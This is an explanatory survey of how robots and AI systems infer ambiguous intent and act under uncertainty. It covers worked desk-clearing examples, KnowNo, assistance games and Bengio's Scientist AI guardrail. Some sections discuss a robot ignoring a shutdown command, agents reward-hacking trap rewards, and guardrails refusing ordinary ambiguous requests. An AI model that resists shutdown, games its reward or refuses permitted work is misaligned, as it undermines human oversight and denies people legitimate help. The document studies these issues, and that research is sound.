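Some systems keep revising the list of possible intentions. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the one behind Eureka) represents what a user wants as a distribution over goals written in plain language. In its system, GOOD, a language model adds and removes goals as the conversation continues, so "buy cake ingredients" can become "vanilla cake for 12" and later gain "no dairy". Of the systems discussed here, GOOD most directly addresses the problem that the list may not include what the user meant.

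Its probabilities are less convincing. The language model compares sets of goals in pairs and picks the more likely one, and the system estimates how often each set wins. Suppose the model compares each pair of the drawer, the dining table and the bin once, and ranks them in that order. The drawer wins both its comparisons, the table wins one of two and the bin wins none. These win rates would be the same whether the model rated the drawer slightly more likely than the bin or fifty times more likely. They rank the readings but don't give the probabilities needed to decide what to do with the papers.

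*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) infers intent from one to three demonstrations, without any instruction. A vision-language model writes several small programs, each representing a possible intent, such as putting utensils in a pot in order of size. A planner then scores how sensible the demonstration would have been under each intent, and the model uses the scores to propose better programs. On new layouts and objects, this raised the success rate by 34 percentage points with one demonstration and 28 with three, compared with planning by a vision-language model alone. The method approximates a posterior over intents, but the robot carries out only the best program.

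Several papers from 2026 use explicit distributions, though over something other than what a person meant:

- *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does put a distribution over reward functions. Its tests use a toy problem with one-dimensional states and actions, and mathematics problems with noisy judges.
- *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) estimates a distribution over the probability that one answer beats another, given examples of someone's preferences.
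- *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways of measuring the uncertainty that comes from having too little human feedback, and notes that most reward models give only a single estimate.
- *GIFT* (2026) has a language model infer intent from demonstrations on a real robot arm, but its distribution is over the paths the arm might take.

In *Track-and-Complete* (2026), a vision-language model watches a video of a person failing at a task, infers what they were trying to do and writes three candidate rewards for a humanoid robot. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) searches for a reward program that explains expert demonstrations, including some on Android phones. People can inspect the resulting code, but it gives a single reward rather than a weighted set.

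Tests of explicit distributions over intent have therefore stayed fairly small. CLIPS chose among four gems or up to a dozen household tasks. The robots in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* only picked up, moved and placed objects. GOOD moved furthest from a fixed list and was tested on grocery shopping, a simulated household and coding, but language models played the users and did most of the judging. In a small domain, researchers can list every possible intention in advance, so systems rarely fail to propose the right one. Measuring that failure in an ordinary home or office would require asking people what they had meant, including wishes no model had listed.

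## Acting under uncertainty about what was meant: averaging, caution and asking

A robot that has assigned probabilities to possible readings of an instruction still needs a rule for choosing what to do. The standard rule is to maximise expected reward. A robot that follows only this rule behaves exactly like one that is certain of a single, suitably chosen reward function.

### Many readings, one average

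Let P(t) be the probability of reading t and R_t the reward function it determines. Under a policy π, the expected total reward over all the readings is

Σ_t P(t) × E_π[R_t(s₀, a₀) + γR_t(s₁, a₁) + …]

Sums and averages can change places, so this equals

E_π[R̄(s₀, a₀) + γR̄(s₁, a₁) + …], where R̄(s, a) = Σ_t P(t) × R_t(s, a)

The second expression contains only the single reward function R̄, not the separate readings. Any policy that is best for R̄ is also best for the whole distribution, so once the robot has R̄, it can discard the distribution without doing any worse.

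The result holds only if the probabilities stay fixed while the robot works. Suppose the owner will shout if the robot moves a tax form toward the bin. The shout is evidence about which reading the owner meant, so a good policy would wait for it. R̄ doesn't account for this evidence because it uses the initial probabilities throughout.

Uncertainty can therefore change behaviour, beyond its effect on the average, in three ways. The robot may be able to learn more, by watching or asking. It may be averse to risk, and give bad outcomes more weight than their probability. Or it may have a rule for abstaining when no reading is probable enough. (If stopping merely had a known payoff under each reading, it would be one more action with an average of its own.)

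The lava experiments on inverse reward design illustrate the second way. If a robot thinks lava is equally likely to be good or bad, by the same amount, its average weight on lava is zero. If it maximised expected reward, it would cross the lava to save a few steps. The robots that stayed out did so because they planned cautiously.

### The desk in numbers

Suppose the robot has two readings of "Clear the desk before my guests arrive" and gives 70% to the papers being rubbish. It can bin them or file them, with these invented payoffs:

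| | Papers are rubbish (70%) | Papers matter (30%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin them | 10 | −20 | 1 |
| File them | 6 | 8 | 6.6 |
| Ask first (costs 1), then do what suits | 9 | 7 | 8.4 |

A robot that keeps only the most probable reading bins the papers, for an expected reward of 1. Averaging over the readings makes it file them instead, because the average includes the 30% chance that binning them causes a large loss. A robot that asked and learned the answer would earn 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 on average, 2.8 more than filing, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 2.8.

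Now let p be the probability that the papers are rubbish. Binning earns 10p − 20(1 − p), which is 30p − 20. Asking earns 10p + 8(1 − p) − 1, or 2p + 7. Binning is better when

30p − 20 > 2p + 7, that is, when p > 27/28, or about 96.4%

A similar comparison with filing, which earns 8 − 2p, shows that the robot should file without asking when p is below 25%. It should ask when p is between 25% and 96.4%.

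A robot that wrongly gives a 98% probability that the papers are rubbish is above the upper threshold. It expects a reward of 9.4 from binning them and 8.96 from asking, so it bins them without asking. If the correct probability was 70%, it has given up 7.4 points of expected reward to avoid the 1-point penalty for a question. Its decision rule was fine, and better planning wouldn't have helped. Milder overconfidence does less harm here, since a robot that estimated 95% instead of 70% would still ask.

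How confident the robot should be before acting without asking depends on the stakes, so no single threshold suits every case. If binning papers that mattered earned 6 instead of −20, the robot should ask only when the probability is between 25% and 50%.

### Whose points are worth more

Averaging the rewards from two readings treats a point under one as worth the same as a point under the other. But multiplying a reward function by 10 leaves its best policy unchanged, so a language model that writes a separate reward program for each reading may not put them on the same scale.

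Suppose the program for the first reading scores outcomes out of 100 and the other program keeps its old scale. Binning rubbish now earns 100 and filing it earns 60. The averages become 64 for binning and 44.4 for filing, so the robot bins the papers, even though the probability of the first reading is still 70%. Multiplying the first program's original scores by any factor above 3 reverses the choice.

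The usual fix is to rescale each reward so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1. In this example, rescaling makes things worse because it removes the difference between a mistake that loses 4 points and one that loses 28. Binning scores 1 and filing 0 under the first reading, and the reverse under the second, so their average scores are the probabilities of the two readings, 0.7 and 0.3. The robot again follows the most probable reading.

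A common scale has to preserve the sizes of the mistakes. One way to get it is to ask the owner about risks that span both readings, for example the highest chance of losing an important paper they would accept to have a drawer free of rubbish. With the payoffs above, the answer should be 12.5%, because binning becomes better than filing once p exceeds 87.5%. A language model could estimate that figure, but the estimate would be another guess about this owner, and it affects the decision as much as the probabilities do.

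Adding a constant to every outcome's reward under one reading doesn't change which option has the highest average reward, since it shifts all the options equally. But it can distort methods that compare rewards across readings or models. According to *RewardUQ*, training on comparisons determines only the differences between rewards, not their overall level. Several reward models could rank every answer identically and still appear to disagree, because one scores them all 5 points higher than another. *RewardUQ* addresses this with a training penalty that keeps each model's rewards centred around zero.

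### Three kinds of caution and one formula

The most cautious rule ignores probabilities and picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. For the desk, the worst outcome is −20 for binning and 6 for filing, so the robot files the papers even if it assigns a 99.9% probability to their being rubbish. If it can ask, it always does, because the worst outcome of asking is 7. The rule is also sensitive to which readings are listed, since adding a far-fetched one under which touching the papers is a catastrophe would stop the robot from clearing the desk.

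A milder rule subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that averaging, the worst case and the penalty are versions of one expression. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chat assistants on people's choices.) They replace an uncertain reward r with

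r̃ = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

The formula comes from imagining an adversary who may swap the believed distribution for a worse one. The further apart the two are, the more the swap counts against the adversary, and β sets how much. When β is very high, the adversary can change nothing and r̃ is the ordinary average. As β falls towards zero, r̃ approaches the worst outcome. If the rewards follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², r̃ is μ − σ²/(2β), which is the penalty rule.

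Here is the desk again, now with 90% on rubbish and no chance to ask:

| Rule | Bin | File | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7 | 6.2 | Bin |
| r̃ with β = 10 | −0.7 | 6.2 | File |
| Variance penalty with β = 10 | 2.95 | 6.18 | File |
| Worst case | −20 | 6 | File |

The variance penalty is an approximation, since the two possible outcomes are not normally distributed, and it fails badly when caution is strong. At β = 1 it gives binning a value of −33.5, which is lower than the value of either possible outcome. Hahami and colleagues warn of this problem in their example, where eight of ten reward models score an answer well and two flag it.

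The paper also derives a mirror image of the formula, β log E[e^(r/β)], from a different but equally standard starting point. Under this version, uncertainty *raises* the effective reward, and with β = 10, binning would be worth 9.0. A probability distribution therefore doesn't imply caution by itself, so designers have to add it and choose how much. The paper is purely theoretical, with no training runs to show how much caution is useful.

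### Doubt from thin data and doubt about the person

Most work on uncertain rewards concerns reward models trained on too little data. The common method is to train an *ensemble*, several reward models that differ in their random starting points or training samples, and use their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. The disagreement shrinks as the models are trained on more comparisons.

Disagreement between reward models does not capture doubt about what one person meant. Suppose five reward models learn from a million comparisons in which 70% of people preferred the bin. All five will learn nearly the same reward gap between bin and drawer, log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. A penalty on their disagreement will therefore be close to zero, and the trained policy will favour the bin for everyone. The low disagreement is justified for the population, but the ensemble has no information about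 this particular desk, and another million comparisons from other people would not provide any.

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating the first kind of doubt. Two use ensembles, one randomly switches off parts of a network, and one uses a Bayesian final layer. No method was consistently best. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method, especially whether the model had already been tuned to score answers. Gains shrank as models got larger, which the paper attributes to larger models being more overconfident. *RewardUQ* didn't train any policies on these rewards, so it can't show which estimate best resists exploitation.

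Differences between people can also disappear into a model of human error. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, assume one true reward r for everybody and give each annotator a reliability s, so that

P(annotator prefers answer 1) = σ(s × (r₁ − r₀))

This yields a confidence interval for each reward, so a cautious system can pick the answer with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate. The model suits annotators who differ in care or expertise. But if most of a group throws paper away, the model would give someone who keeps every scrap a low or even negative s, which would mark them as careless or adversarial. The interval would narrow around the majority's reward.

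### What an uncertainty penalty buys, and what it costs

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tries to use both sources of doubt. An agent keeps five estimates of each action's long-run value, with mean μ and spread σ_m, while three simulated annotators score the same action with spread σ_h. The agent then ranks actions by

J = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

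where λ, α and β set the strength of the discount. The main tests use small grids with a goal worth 10 points and "trap" squares that pay 4 points but are bad under the true objective.

An ordinary agent visited the trap 16.2 times, while the discounting agent almost never did. With discounting, the observed reward fell from 57.8 to 9.1, but the true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0. In the most informative ablation, an agent that measured both kinds of uncertainty but still maximised the raw reward visited the trap 13.5 times, only slightly less often than the ordinary agent. This fits the averaging result, since estimating uncertainty has little effect unless the objective uses the estimate.

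The size of the benefit is hard to trust. One simulated annotator scores erratically specifically on the traps, so the spread in scores marks them in advance. Real annotators might not be erratic in the same places. The reported numbers also conflict. The discounting agent visits traps 274 times in one table and 10 times in another, for grids of the same size. The gap between observed and true return is reported as 3.2, but the returns are 9.1 and −4.0, which differ by 13.1.

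Caution also had drawbacks. On the largest grid, the discounting agent earned an average reward of 1.23. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, so this average suggests that the agent seldom reached it. Training also took two to three times as much computation.

The formula can also favour risky actions when values are negative. With a 40% probability on rubbish, binning the papers has a mean of −8 and a standard deviation of 14.7. With Singha's settings, and counting all of that spread as annotator disagreement, J is −8/15.7, or about −0.5. Binning the papers therefore scores higher than a certain loss of 1, despite its worse average. Singha's proof that uncertainty always lowers the score covers only positive values.

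Any penalty on disagreement also fails when the models share the same error. If five reward models learned from the same judge, and the judge can't see behind the desk, all five will give high scores to pushing papers there. The average, the worst case and the variance-penalised score will then be the same, and all too high. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) states in its subtitle that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. According to Hahami and colleagues, it reports that taking the worst case can do worse than averaging when the ensemble is small or its members are too similar.

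Ensembles still help when individual models misjudge answers. One model may overrate a strange answer that the others don't, and the penalty for disagreement then removes the incentive to produce it. However, training will tend to find answers that all the models overrate. There should be fewer of these if the models have different training data or different judges.

### A rule for asking, with a guarantee

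The calculation that led the robot to ask assumed accurate probabilities. KnowNo, a method from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), works even when they are inaccurate. Given an instruction and a description of the scene, a language model writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds E, "an option not listed here", and records the probability the model gives each letter. It then puts every option whose probability is above a threshold into a set. If the set has one member, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

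The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets it from past cases:

1. Collect N scenarios in which the person's intent is known.
2. For each, compute the score 1 − f, where f is the probability the model gave the right option.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate ε, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Call it q.
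4. From then on, keep every option with a probability of at least 1 − q.

The right option then lands in the set with probability at least 1 − ε, however poor the model's probabilities are.

Suppose the overconfident robot assigns 98% to the bin and 2% to the drawer at each of 400 desks, but 30% of the owners want the drawer. The score is 0.02 for the 280 desks whose owners want the bin and 0.98 for the other 120. With ε = 15%, the position is 341, so q is 0.98 and the threshold is 0.02. Both options now pass, so the robot asks every time. Calibration hasn't improved the model's predictions about papers, but it has shown that the robot should ask even when this model gives an option only 2%.

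Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot in an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85%. It planned correctly 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of cases, whereas a robot that never asked planned correctly 62% of the time. A simpler rule, which added options until their combined stated probability passed a fixed threshold, needed help in 81% of cases to achieve the same success rate. With GPT-3.5, a weaker model, KnowNo still planned correctly 87% of the time but asked for help in 86% of cases. On a longer sorting task with a 75% target, the robot asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. These models are old, and better ones should need to ask less often.

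The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- New scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration set. If the 400 desks had been in an office where only 10% of papers mattered, the threshold would have been 0.98 and the robot would have stopped asking. In a home where 30% matter, it would then fail 30% of the time.
- The person answers faithfully. For the desk, simple arithmetic shows that once more than about 16% of the owner's replies are wrong, filing without asking is better than asking and obeying.
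- The text describes the scene correctly, and the robot can carry out the chosen step. In the kitchen, 87% of plans were right but only 76% of tasks succeeded.

It is also an average over scenarios. If at most 30% of instructions are ambiguous, a robot could get half of those wrong and still meet an 85% target, as long as it gets every clear instruction right. All failures also count equally toward ε, so losing a tax form counts the same as misplacing a mug. A designer who wants to treat these failures differently would need to set a stricter target where mistakes are more serious, or go back to payoffs.

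Option E deserves more attention than it usually gets. It lets the person supply an intention that the model never listed.

### From "which one?" to "what do you want?"

In KnowNo the language model scores actions directly. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, put intentions back in. Their vision-language model first lists what the user may want, with probabilities, then scores each option under each intention, and the system adds up the results:

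P(option | instruction) = Σ_θ P(option | θ) × P(θ | instruction)

Suppose a user tells a robot, "Put the block in my dominant-hand side hole," and every candidate movement ends in the right-hand hole. The language model strongly favours the right when asked directly. When first asked about the user's intentions, it allows for the user being left-handed and gives some probability to "none of the above". After calibration, the robot acts if one movement remains, asks the user if several options remain, and requests a physical correction if only "none of the above" remains.

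With a target of 85%, this method met the coverage goal in simulation and on a real arm, with fewer needless questions than the alternatives. When the model reasoned step by step and then stated probabilities, it classified nearly everything as ambiguous, so in some versions the robot asked almost every time. On ambiguous instructions, asking raised success by 15 percentage points over an uncalibrated system, but that is only about three of the 20 trials per condition. Still, this is one of the few experiments in which an explicit distribution over intentions changes what a robot does.

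Other recent work tries to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that conformal prediction more often narrows the set to a single option, and reports large reductions in requests for help. *PACT* (2026) limits how many questions a robot assistant can ask each day. Under such a limit, asking about the papers on the desk is worthwhile only if it helps more than the best question the robot would then be unable to ask that evening.

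All these robots ask a person to settle a choice already in front of them. A question can also explore what someone wants before any choice comes up. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes and then predict their decisions on new cases. They describe the aim as keeping a weighted sum low:

α × the user's effort + β × the disagreement between the user and the model's predictions

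GPT-4 asked either open questions, yes-or-no questions or questions about invented examples. Each of the 388 participants dealt with one of three subjects: which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a program should accept. The interviews were often more informative than instructions or labelled examples from the participants, and people reported less effort. The questions also raised considerations that participants hadn't thought of. Such a question could bring up the papers that the desk's owner never thought to mention.

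GPT-4 chose its questions by following a prompt, with no explicit record of what remained uncertain. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) tested whether such a record helps. Its system tracks a distribution over the user's preferences and asks the user to make the comparison that should reduce uncertainty most. These questions led to better predictions than comparisons the language model chose alone. Given the same answers, the distribution also predicted people's choices better than a prompted model did.

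The most informative question isn't always the most useful one. If the robot is completely unsure whether the owner prefers the left or the right drawer, an answer would remove a full bit of uncertainty, but it is worth nothing if either drawer is acceptable. The question about the papers, with odds of 70/30, removes slightly less uncertainty, about 0.88 bits, but is worth 2.8 points because the answer can change what the robot does.

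### Deference and the off switch

In the methods so far, the designer decides when the robot should ask. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed making asking and watching part of the robot's objective. In an *assistance game*, a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. The robot receives the same reward as the person, so it benefits from learning what that function is. The person benefits from teaching the robot, and may get more reward by showing it something informative than by just doing the task well. For example, an owner might file one important sheet first, slowly, so that the robot sees it.

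Their 2017 paper *The Off-Switch Game* uses this idea to ask when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the person decide. Let U be the value of the plan to the person, with 0 for switching off. If the person stops the robot exactly when U is negative, waiting earns E[max(U, 0)], and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the value of the better option, acting or switching off. The robot never loses by waiting, and it gains whenever it is unsure whether U is positive or negative.

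If the plan is to bin the papers, then at 70% confidence acting earns 1 on average and waiting earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot does better if the owner can stop it, because a "stop" would give it information it lacks. At 98%, acting earns 9.4 and waiting 9.8, so the advantage of waiting falls to 0.4, and at 100% it is zero.

People also make mistakes, so suppose the owner answers wrongly a fraction e of the time, stopping good plans and allowing bad ones. If the robot is 70% sure its plan is good, waiting earns 7 − 13e, which is better than acting without asking if e is below about 46%. If it is 98% sure, waiting earns 9.8 − 10.2e, and acting is better once e exceeds about 4%. The 2017 paper found the same trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the person's reliability. Singha objects that assistance games need strong assumptions about human rationality, and here whether the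 robot defers depends directly on those assumptions.

Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) challenges a different assumption, that the true reward is among those the robot considers possible. (CIRL is short for the title of the 2016 paper.) Carey constructs cases in which a programmer's mistake in the set of possible rewards removes the robot's reason to obey a shutdown command. In the desk example, suppose every reading the robot considers treats the papers as rubbish, and the readings differ only in which bin to use. If the owner shouts "Stop!", the robot concludes that the owner has made a mistake, since stopping is wrong under every reading, and carries on. Repeating the command doesn't help, because the correct reading isn't among those the robot considers.

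The same failure can happen gradually. A robot that defers only because it is uncertain will defer less as it learns. This is fine if it has learned what the person meant, but dangerous if it has settled on the closest wrong interpretation.

A partial answer is to reserve some probability for "something I haven't listed", as KnowNo does with option E. Suppose the robot gives this option 5%. It estimates a 90% chance that the owner would shout "Stop!" if the intended meaning were unlisted, and a 1% chance that the owner would shout it by mistake otherwise. After one shout, the probability of an unlisted meaning rises to 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0095), or about 83%. But an unlisted meaning has no reward function, so the robot can't choose its next action by maximising expected reward. Someone has to give it a separate rule, such as "stop and wait".

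Carey concludes that systems should obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, for instance that one small, checked module works correctly, so that obedience doesn't depend on the whole prior and the whole set of rewards being right.

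## Scientist AI as a source of probabilities about what people want

If a robot wrongly assigns a 98% probability to the papers being rubbish, it will bin them no matter how good its decision rule is. Most of the systems described so far get such probabilities from a language model. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, wants to train a different kind of model to supply them. He calls the design Scientist AI and leads LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit trying to build it.

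The central part, the Predictor, receives a statement y and some context x, and returns a probability that y is true. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define the ideal answer as

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Dₙ is the training data, a list of n records, and P₀ is a broad prior over causal explanations of the world, such as one that favours short explanations. This is Bayes' rule again, and the evidence is a large part of what people have written. In the desk example, y could be "The owner wants the loose papers kept", and x could be the instruction and a description of the room. An ideal Predictor would return the posterior that the robot needs.

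### What somebody said and what is true

Before training, the developers relabel direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems as *factual statements*. They relabel nearly everything else as *communication acts*, which record that a certain source said or wrote something at a certain time. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "Red is the best color", which expresses a preference and therefore enters the data only as something somebody said. The owner's instruction would enter the same way, as "At six o'clock the owner said, 'Clear the desk before my guests arrive'", which is true whatever the owner wanted done with the papers.

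The owner's intention is a *latent variable*, which means that it is absent from the data and the Predictor must infer its probability. Bengio and colleagues class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so they never expect to have records of them. A second component, the Explainer, suggests latent statements that might account for a record. If the record contains a claim, one of these statements must be that the claim is true. Training adjusts the Predictor so that its probabilities for these statements help explain the data.

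Suppose a visitor glances at the desk and the owner says, "Ignore that, it's all junk." The Explainer would have to suggest that the papers are junk, but it could also suggest that the owner is embarrassed by the mess. If 60% of owners with worthless papers would say this, and 40% of owners with important ones, the remark raises the probability that the papers are junk from 50% to only 60%, whereas a system that took the owner at their word would be almost certain.

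A language model instead predicts what text is likely to come next. In a 2026 podcast interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that this only reveals what some person would say, and that a false claim repeated often enough can become the model's answer. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that current models mostly don't repeat conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, but said they do reproduce biases that most people share.

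Like the Predictor, a prompted language model can compare how likely different owners would be to make a remark, and some systems for inferring intent already use one this way. The two differ mainly in their training objectives. The Predictor's objective is lowest when its answers match the posterior, while a chat model's later training favours answers that raters prefer, whether or not the stated confidence is right.

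### From probabilities to actions

The simplest use of the Predictor is as a *guardrail*, a check on what another part of the system wants to do. The designers describe a harmful event H in ordinary words. Before the system releases an answer, it asks the Predictor how likely H is if the answer goes out and how likely H is if it doesn't. It withholds the answer when

log-odds of H if released − log-odds of H if withheld ≥ α

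where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)) and α is a limit that the designers choose. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%, and estimates a 30% chance that revealing this number would lead to harm, so the system gives no prediction. The comparison with withholding matters a lot. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds by about 3.7. If it were 29%, the increase would be only about 0.05, because the answer would hardly change anything.

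Bengio proposes that, in the near term, the same check could vet the actions of an existing agent that nobody fully trusts. He also wants to build an agent from the Predictor itself. He told 80,000 Hours that this system would estimate the probability that an action both achieves the user's goal and meets a safety goal, and would use those estimates to choose its actions. The guardrail would reject any action whose predicted harm is above a threshold, which he thinks society should set.

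When an instruction is unclear, the probability of achieving the user's goal is an average over the possible readings. By the averaging result, an agent that only maximised this probability would act as if it had one fixed goal. As with KnowNo, it would also treat all failures as equally bad, so the separate question about harm has to account for how much worse some mistakes are than others.

The guardrail rule also assumes that withholding an answer or action is the cautious choice. Withholding an answer about toxins usually is cautious, but a robot that stops halfway may leave a full mug balanced on the papers. Bengio and colleagues say an agent would need a conservative default action for such cases. Here the default could be putting the papers in the drawer or asking the owner.

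### Whether an unclear instruction leads to a refusal

Bengio doesn't think anyone can write a mathematical formula for harm that works in human affairs. He would describe harm in ordinary language and rely on the Predictor to account for the different meanings. He told 80,000 Hours that when a harm has several interpretations, the prediction becomes less certain, moving away from 0 and 1, "which means probably the request will be rejected".

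Two readings are enough to test this. Let w be the probability the Predictor gives to the papers mattering. Suppose binning them would be harmful with probability 0.95 if they matter and 0.01 if they don't. The predicted harm is

0.95w + 0.01(1 − w)

If the guardrail refuses anything above 5%, it behaves like this:

| What the Predictor estimates | Predicted harm of binning | Result |
|---|---|---|
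| 30% that the papers matter | 29% | Refused |
| 2% that the papers matter | 2.9% | Allowed |
| No probability on the papers mattering | 1% | Allowed |

Bengio's claim holds in the first row. The robot would refuse whenever w is above about 4.3%, so even a fairly unlikely harmful reading would stop it. But if the correct value is 30%, the other two rows are confident errors, and the guardrail receives no sign that the evidence doesn't support the low number.

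Uncertainty about what an instruction means can also make a system less cautious. If the Predictor considered only the reading in which the papers matter, it would put the probability of harm at 95%. Assigning a 70% probability to the reading in which they are rubbish lowers this to 29%. With a limit of 5%, the robot refuses in both cases, but with a limit of 50%, it refuses in the first and goes ahead in the second. So uncertainty about meaning produces refusals only if the limit is low, and a low limit will block many ordinary requests, since most instructions are ambiguous in some way.

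A prediction of 29% could reflect uncertainty about the owner's wishes, or a clumsy gripper that damages the owner's things 29% of the time. Asking the owner helps only in the first case. The Predictor has an advantage over a judge that gives a single score, because a designer can add each reading of the owner's wishes to the context and ask again. Answers of 95% and 1% would show that the prediction depends on what the owner wants, while 29% both times would show that it doesn't. The guardrail rule doesn't require these extra questions, but they seem worth asking.

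Bengio also wants the system to estimate how reliable its own probabilities are. His talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* explains how to do this for uncertain events. Whether harm will occur is uncertain, but the claim "the posterior probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95" is either true or false once the prior and data are fixed. If the Predictor's error is at most 3 percentage points, a guardrail with a 5% limit should allow only actions with a predicted probability of harm below 2%, so it would block the action in the second row.

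However, this margin covers only the Predictor's error in approximating the exact posterior, and more computation should shrink that error. It doesn't cover the possibility that the exact posterior is itself misleading. If the data contain little about people like this owner, the exact posterior probability might be 2.9%, and a Predictor that reproduced it perfectly would have no approximation error to justify a margin.

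The last row lacks what Bengio and colleagues call *semantic coverage*. A Predictor has this property if it doesn't confidently exclude the intended reading unless the data logically rule it out. They assume that, with enough data and computation, the Predictor will have it for the kinds of statements that matter. They argue for this informally, partly on the grounds that today's language models already show a good grasp of meaning. The models do, but they often commit to one reading even when they can list others. It is reasonable to hope that a different training objective would prevent this, but that needs testing.

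### What the paper proves

The main theorem addresses the worry that training might accidentally produce a Predictor that underestimates harm in a systematic way. It starts by sorting all possible Predictors into bands according to their training loss, a measure of how far their answers are from the posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. Then, at every step of training,

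probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

The proof is a sum over the bands. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, for example, the probability would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the result is simple algebra once C exists, and that neither R nor C can be computed in practice. Tests could find many dangerous Predictors in one band, which would show that R is larger than claimed, but not finding them wouldn't prove that R is small.

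The case for a small R is that serious harm usually takes many coordinated mistakes. In one of their examples, a chatbot damages the mental health of 100 users, and the guardrail has to miss 100 dangerous turns with each of them. If 1% of Predictors would make any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. (The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the figure is only illustrative.)

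The argument for a small C depends on *consequence-invariance*, which means that training never uses the effects of the Predictor's answers as a signal. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his own team will lose and then plays badly to make the prediction come true. Training a model to predict the future well could reward the same behavior. The Predictor is therefore trained only on a fixed set of past records, never by reinforcement learning on outcomes. It can still answer questions about the possible effects of its predictions.

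The theorem gives little protection against misread instructions. A single wrong estimate is enough to lose a tax form, so on the same illustrative figures, 1% of Predictors would be dangerous. The theorem addresses hidden goals, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computation.

The theorem also uses the posterior Pₙ, not real-world outcomes, to measure how dangerous it is to use a Predictor. If Pₙ gives a 2% chance that the papers matter, the analysis uses 2% even if 30% of such owners want their papers kept. Bengio and colleagues separately assume that a system guarded by the exact posterior would be safe enough overall. Checking each answer doesn't guarantee this, because many small risks, each below the limit, can add up.

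The relabelling of the data is also unfinished. The paper gives requirements for separating factual statements from communication acts, but no complete algorithm. It doesn't analyse agents built on the Predictor or interactions between several Predictors, and it assumes that nobody has chosen the data to steer the result. KnowNo's guarantee is narrower, but it is based on cases in which researchers knew what the person wanted, and the 2026 theorem has no equivalent to those cases.

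### What fixes the meaning of "wants"

The Predictor learns from instructions, complaints, thanks and records of what people did, but never from an observed intention. It is therefore unclear what its probability for "The owner wants the papers kept" will measure. It might instead be the probability that the owner would say so if asked. What people want and what they say they want usually match, so training could confuse the two. They differ when, for example, an owner says "just bin it all" late at night and is horrified the next morning that the papers are gone.

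This is an instance of *eliciting latent knowledge*, a problem Christiano, Cotra and Xu described in 2021. A model may have inferred what is true and still answer as a person would, because its developers have no examples of the hidden truth to train it on.

In Bengio's answer, the Predictor learns the factual form of label from theorems, programs and measurements, where the truth is known. It then has to use the same form for claims about people, because the Explainer always includes a claim's truth among the possible explanations for why someone made it. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the verified facts matter mainly because they teach the system this form, which developers can later use to ask about psychology or politics.

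Bengio and colleagues add that a word keeps its usual meaning because that meaning is useful in many contexts. "Wants" appears in paraphrases, translations, contradictions and descriptions of behaviour. A Predictor that gave the word an unusual meaning would need a more complicated explanation of all these records, and the prior gives simpler explanations higher probability.

That is a good argument against strange meanings, but "would say they want" is nearly as simple as the ordinary meaning and fits almost the same records. The proposed tests include translating a statement, rewording it, and comparing the Predictor's answers in the two forms. A consistent wrong meaning could easily pass the translation and rewording tests. Comparing the two forms is more promising, but the testers would need cases like the midnight remark, where they know the person said one thing and wanted another.

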